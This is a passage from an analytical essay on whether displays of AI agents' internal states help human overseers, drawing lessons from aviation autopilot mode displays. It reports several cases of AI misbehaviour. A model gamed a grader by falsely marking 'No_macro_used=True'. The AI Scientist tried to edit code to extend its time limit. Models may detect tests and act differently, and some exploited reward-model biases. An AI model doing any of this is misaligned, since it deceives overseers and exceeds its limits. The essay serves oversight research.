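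Even a successful intervention does not prove that the reading is labelled correctly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same interventions as a belief that "I am being tested". They also object to judging whether a description is true by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

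*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev, who independently built a similar system. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better.

A reading can also be correct but incomplete. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked information about the task from reaching their 122 heads, the model could still carry out most of the operations. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. The 122 heads carried enough information to describe the next step, but other parts of the network could do the same job.

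A model's answer may not depend on much of the reasoning it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how far the answers of 16 leading models depended on each step of their written reasoning. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had been trained to reason, 74 to 88 per cent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

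A reasoning step can be unnecessary without being misleading, since a model may know the answer to an easy question at once and then give a good justification for it. But an overseer who checks such a step for mistakes learns little about whether the answer is right. o4-mini's high scores show that it used the reasoning it wrote, but it may still have left out other things that influenced it. The questions were also short and had known answers, and an agent working for hours has more opportunities to leave something out.

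An overseer can't use the agent's reasoning text and the internal reading to check each other without knowing how each one fails. A disagreement between them is still worth investigating. If the internal reading indicates a test that the reasoning text doesn't mention, one of them is incomplete or wrong, and the overseer can look at what the agent did at that point.

### Whether to show them to an overseer

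The best argument for these displays is that they can reveal what the agent's own account hides. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. Someone skimming the trace would think the line confirmed that the model had followed the rule. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead that grader, but the model wrote nothing about either.

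These displays can also help people find out why a model behaves oddly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its internal state suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data. But the researchers were specialists investigating a known problem, and they had other tools to confirm what they found. An overseer deciding whether to approve an agent's next action has much less time and usually none of those tools.

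An overseer can read more certainty into a display's numbers than the method supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured awareness of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. The result depends partly on how many tokens they sample. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they measured less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

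In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) displayed a chatbot's predicted traits as percentages on a circular chart. They checked the readings against prompts written to produce different levels of each trait. The intended level explained 90 per cent of the variation in readings for the trait with the closest match, but only 34 per cent for hallucination. The chart presented both in the same way, so users couldn't tell which readings were less reliable.

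Displays are also harder to use when they show unfamiliar concepts. A pilot who understands "ALT CAP" knows what it means for the next few seconds of flight, but it is far less clear what an overseer should do about a high score for test awareness while an agent is tidying a database. The 737 MAX's "AOA DISAGREE" message had a similar weakness because its checklist gave pilots no action to take. A display that linked the reading to an action, such as checking whether a script really avoids macros, would be easier to use.

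Descriptions in words can be too easy to believe, though they seem to avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues note that reports of what a model "believes" or "wants" encourage people to see intentions in statistical patterns. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or treat the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. The second mistake resembles trusting an agent because no flag has appeared, and is probably more dangerous for an overseer.

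### What the user studies measured

Two studies tested personality displays on larger groups. In the first, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support, and about half saw the chart of predicted traits. Those who saw it rated it 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness and ended up trusting their chatbot more than the others did (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7). But they revised their designs no more often, produced similar chatbots, and were no more confident of predicting unintended behaviour. The result for trust is also weak, because the change in trust over the session did not reliably differ between the groups. As with the nuclear agent's screens, how much people liked the display was a poor guide to how it affected their work.

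The second study had a more positive result. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rate it on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Some had no display, some had a fixed chart, and some had a chart that updated with every message. People with either chart gave more accurate ratings than those without, by about a third of a standard deviation, and people with the updating chart were more accurate than those with the fixed one by a similar amount.

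However, the study counted ratings as accurate when they were close to the display's own scores. One participant thought the chatbot's replies were kind, ignored the chart and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy. The study counted this as a large error because the internal score for empathy was negative on every turn, though someone reading the conversation might well agree with the participant. Karny and colleagues point out that participants could not just copy the answer because they had to judge the whole conversation. That is a fair point, but agreement with the display still doesn't show that participants could catch a problem.

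The scores also varied in how well they responded to events. In simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, a message written to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but one written to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. A user could easily miss such a small change, and sycophancy is one of the traits they would most want to catch. After each message, the updating display highlighted whichever trait had changed most, however small the change, so a highlight could mark either a serious shift or an ordinary one.

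None of the studies described here measured whether a display of an agent's activations helps overseers catch more of its errors, or how much workload the display adds. Karny and colleagues asked about usability, not mental effort, and people found the updating chart more innovative but the fixed one clearer. The closest thing to a test of error detection is an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which AI auditors had to find the root cause of a model's behaviour after researchers had trained it to misbehave. The cause was that the model knowingly exploited biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Auditors with access to the descriptions could find this without seeing the training data. That is encouraging for automated audits, but it may not carry over to human overseers, who, unlike AI auditors, would tire of reading hundreds of descriptions.

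Karny and colleagues suggest a similar dashboard for agents on long tasks. Before anyone relies on such a dashboard, overseers should test it on runs with planted errors, such as an ignored tool result or a false claim to have followed a rule. One group would see the ordinary trace, and another would see the trace plus the internal readings. Some readings should be wrong, because otherwise an overseer who accepts every reading would look the same as one who checks them.

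## What the cases share and where autopilots and learned agents differ

Showing overseers the state of the automation has helped some and hindered others. The table compares the main cases, with a dash where a case has no usable comparison.

| Display | Overseers | Competing load | Error detection | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mode labels in four accidents | Airline crews | Landing | Too late to recover | One captain read the mode, but the crew could not cancel it | – |
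| Standard mode labels, a few of them false | 20 Boeing 747 pilots | Flying a simulator | Noticed one false label in 60 chances | 4 of 20 corrected a mode that blocked the descent | – |
| Labels for the aircraft's behaviour | 27 MD-11 pilots | Simulated flight with pauses | – | Better, partly because of training | – |
| Green borders around controlled readings | 20 people with varied flying experience | Calling out changes in a video | Better for mode changes | – | Lower |
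| Alerts about a bad sensor, but no label for MCAS | Two 737 MAX crews | Flying by hand | Neither crew recovered | The Lion Air crew never identified the cause | – |
| A recommender's reasoning | 131 students | None | No better for wrong advice | – | Slightly lower |
| Automatic devices, mostly beside the equipment | Licensed nuclear crews | Running a plant | Better | Better in one of two experiments | Lower |
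| An agent's plan and progress on separate screens | Licensed nuclear crews | Running a plant | Worse | No difference | No difference |
| A panel explaining task handoffs | 24 Army aviators | Up to four tasks | Slightly better for warning lights | Worse comprehension | Ratings unchanged |
| A ship-steering system's reasoning | 34 navigators | None | – | Better but slower | No difference |
| An agent's trace with an added overview | 12 technology workers | None | No difference | – | – |
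| A graph of an agent's run | 20 regular users of agents | None | Better | Better | – |
| A live panel of an agent's decisions | 16 users of agents | Other work while waiting | – | Felt more involved | Higher |
| An approval request stating the consequence | 80 volunteers | None | Better than a short description | – | – |
| A chatbot's internal traits | 246 people | Talking to the chatbot | – | Closer to the display's own scores | – |

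The rows don't form a ranking, because the tasks differ too much. In five rows, the person's only job was to judge the automation, while most pilots also have other work to do. In a 1993 chapter that introduces Sarter and Woods's simulator studies, Woods warned that experiments on simple tasks can leave out parts of the work that matter in complex ones.

### Something to compare with

Overseers with no competing task mostly benefited from the extra information or did about as well without it. Results were mixed among busier people, even among nuclear crews, so a heavy workload alone doesn't make a display harmful.

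Information about the automation also tends to make people agree with it, whether or not it is right. When people did catch more errors, the display had usually given them something to check the automation's work against. Users of the graph could compare it with the original prompt, and the approval request showed the user's restriction next to the action's consequence.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology lab that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent has to work out from video data when a walking fruit fly's legs are on the ground. The lead researcher plots the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, he knows without reading the agent's steps that something has gone wrong.

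The plot doesn't reveal every error, though, so someone still has to review the agent's method when it matters as much as the answer. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible. In another task, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies but used the speed of just one. By chance the answer was close enough to pass, and the team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached it.

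### Finite modes and open-ended states

An autopilot has a limited number of modes, and its makers can write down the rules for all of them. A typical airliner has about 25, according to Boeing researchers cited in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008). Engineers can therefore search the rules systematically for problems. A team from NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins did a partial search on a simplified model of a regional jet's autopilot and still found hidden modes, ignored pilot inputs and missing feedback.

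Pilots have trouble even with a documented system. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers made the vertical mode change without a command. The display showed every change as usual, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. If trained pilots have this much trouble with 25 modes, users of agents should probably expect at least as many surprises.

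Aviation's remedies are harder to transfer. The FAA working group's 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, recommended that designers reduce the number and complexity of modes, and Boeing has presented a design with only seven. An agent has no comparable list of modes to shorten. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions or every failure in advance. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue similarly from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. Control requires a known system and enough feedback, so they think that if an agent's scope of action is unrestricted, designers cannot build controls that limit its failures.

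However, designers can restrict that scope, and the restrictions work rather like modes. The surrounding software can enforce and accurately display settings for whether an agent may delete files, use the internet or spend money. The agent must not be able to change these settings. Passi and Singh give the example of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

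Agents also change faster than aircraft. A recommendation to the FAA on pilot training notes that existing cockpits will stay in service for the foreseeable future, so crews need to understand each mode thoroughly. Pilots can use that knowledge for years, but an agent's user may learn how it behaves just before a new model replaces it. However, developers can fix a bad agent display quickly, while the cost of retraining pilots has kept better mode displays out of airliners.

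### Trained pilots and untrained users

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2024) notes that pilots qualify on each type of airliner and that their simulator training routinely includes planted faults. Most users of agents get no comparable training, so drivers may be a closer comparison for them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that drivers sometimes learn about new driver-assistance features only from written notes that come with a software update, without having to pass an exam. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles because their controls might not stop drivers from misusing the automatic steering. The remedy was another software update, and reading the summary of changes was optional.

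A label that relies on the reader's knowledge, such as "ALT CAP", will probably work less well for agents than for aircraft. Training doesn't fully prevent overreliance either, since Kahn and colleagues conclude that interfaces contribute to it even among pilots.

Some users of agents, however, are experts in the task, such as the researcher who knows how a fly walks. They may need little training in how the agent works if the display uses the terms of their own field. Users who delegate a task because they cannot do it themselves are in the weakest position. When coding agents produced silent defects, beginners fixed far fewer of them than advanced programmers did. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who delegate while they are still learning may never develop the skills they need to oversee the work.

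### Speed, numbers and the chance to stop

A pilot watches one aircraft, while an overseer may be responsible for several agents that produce text faster than anyone can read it. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two US presidents whose birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute.

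The problem is much worse with large groups of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had more than 70,000 messages and files to review, along with about 1,300 very long transcripts. At ten seconds each, the messages and files alone would take one person about 194 hours. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Designers of cockpit displays assume that one person can keep up with the system, which is impossible at this scale.

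An overseer can often stop an agent, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to study the display. The Amsterdam crew had less than two minutes to notice the wrong throttle mode, but an agent tidying a database could wait until the next morning. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. Still, a display for an agent that waits can be more detailed and take longer to read than one for a pilot approaching a runway.

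Many of an agent's actions are also reversible, so overseers can correct them afterwards. Manheim and Homewood compare this to banks, which sometimes catch a fraudulent transaction in time to reverse it. They suggest a simple measure for supervision that has no better one:

`share of failures corrected = coverage × detection × remediation`

The share of failures that an overseer corrects is coverage (the share that come up for review) times detection (the share of those that the reviewer recognises) times remediation (the share of recognised failures that someone can put right). If coverage is 80 per cent, detection is 54 per cent, about what people managed with the agent traces, and remediation is 90 per cent, the overseer corrects 39 per cent of all failures. A better display that raised detection to 75 per cent would bring this to 54 per cent. If remediation were only 20 per cent, the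 overseer would correct just 12 per cent even with the better display. Backups and undo functions can therefore matter as much as the display.

### Explanations, false reports and tests

Wiener's pilots wanted to know why the automation acted as it did, which they often can't learn from a mode label. An agent can answer follow-up questions in plain language, much like the talkative colleague Norman wanted in the cockpit. Aviation has moved partway towards this. Rosenkrans describes FAA guidance on "bark before bite" alerts, which warn pilots when an autopilot is holding a sustained correction or nearing its limits, for example because of a fuel imbalance. An agent, however, might comment on a problem that no engineer had anticipated.

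The comment may also be false. Passi and Singh call an agent's account of its own reasons a poor and possibly harmful substitute for a proper audit. The cockpit cases make this risk look smaller than it is for agents, because the mode labels in the four landing accidents were apparently correct. An agent's overseer will probably see false information more often than a pilot does, and may have less chance of discovering it from what happens next. A crew can notice that the aircraft has flown through its assigned altitude, but an overseer may never see any sign that a ticket price was invented.

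Tests are also less informative for agents than for autopilots. An autopilot follows the same rules in a simulator as in service, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in real use. An overseer who has learned from tests which mistakes to expect may watch for the wrong ones. Aviation has had a similar problem when testing pilots. For example, Boeing tested their responses to MCAS without the accompanying alarms.

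Mitchell and colleagues raise a further difference and a potential problem that follows from it. An autopilot doesn't change because a captain accepts what it does, but developers often train language models on human feedback. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as success, training could produce more such summaries and discourage scrutiny. A display could then become less useful over time even as its users grow happier with it.

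### The case for learning from aviation

Sellen and Horvitz argue that designers of AI systems should draw on aviation and other work with automation. They say people are poor at watching for rare events, struggle to take over a task they have not been following, lose skills they don't practise, and trust automated output too readily. They cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people found it hard to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways people and agents fail together, also cites the cockpit research on mode error and automation surprise.

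These lessons are about people, so they don't depend on whether a machine has 25 modes or no fixed number of them. This is a good reason to take the cockpit record seriously. Lessons about particular displays are less certain. Accurate confidence labels did not help the students in the drone task overall, even though Sellen and Horvitz recommend showing users a system's confidence when it is accurate. Skraaning and Jamieson's screens for an agent did not help nuclear crews either.

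Sellen and Horvitz also like the "co-pilot" metaphor, mainly because it leaves a human in charge. But a human co-pilot is a trained colleague who could land the aircraft alone, and users cannot assume the same of an AI agent. For some jobs, Sellen and Horvitz suggest having the software monitor the person instead, as a spelling checker does. This avoids the problem of attention, but it leaves people doing much of the work they would use an agent to avoid.

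### Oversight as an organisational problem

Passi and Singh think it is a mistake to focus on individual overseers. They argue that people can step in effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They say companies tend to add confirmation prompts and pause buttons because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The user then becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures caused by other people's decisions. Passi and Singh want organisations to give overseers time and training, to specify who may halt an agent or revoke its access, and to secure the right to inspect a vendor's records after an incident.

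A display cannot provide any of these things. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that no improvement to an interface will fully solve the fatigue of approving requests for hours. They recommend breaks, changes of task, regular practice without AI, and keeping the overseer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations include a person only to meet a formal requirement, in a system not designed to respect that person's judgement.

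Kahn and colleagues compare two US military systems to show how much an organisation's policies matter. Army training and procedures for the Patriot missile system encouraged people to rely on the automation, while Navy training and procedures for the AEGIS combat system favoured human judgement. Neither approach prevented every accident, and a bias against the automation caused harm in the AEGIS case. They also discuss the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those responsible accepted the system's erroneous output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, so showing them another screen of evidence would probably have made little difference.

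New automation can also disrupt how people work together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of air traffic control, where people coordinate through shared tools and records. Automating one controller's task can disrupt this coordination even if the system does the task well. A study that tests one person at one screen would not detect the problem.

The organisational argument is persuasive, but it doesn't really count against learning from aviation. The accidents involved organisational decisions too, such as Air Inter's choice to leave out ground proximity warnings and Boeing's choice to leave MCAS out of the manual. Airlines also have licensing, incident reports and independent investigators, which most users of agents lack. A company that copied the cockpit's displays without these institutions would copy only part of how aviation manages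 automation.

Better organisation cannot replace a good display either. The students in the drone task had no employer pressing them to approve, but they still accepted a good deal of wrong advice. A well-rested overseer with full authority to stop an agent could also believe a green tick beside an invented price. The organisational evidence is limited too. Passi and Singh's comes largely from fieldwork in one lab, and Kahn and colleagues' from case studies. These are useful for showing how oversight fails, but they don't measure how many more errors people would catch with extra time or authority. An employer could measure this by giving every overseer the same agent and display, and varying how much time they have and whether they can stop the work without asking a manager.
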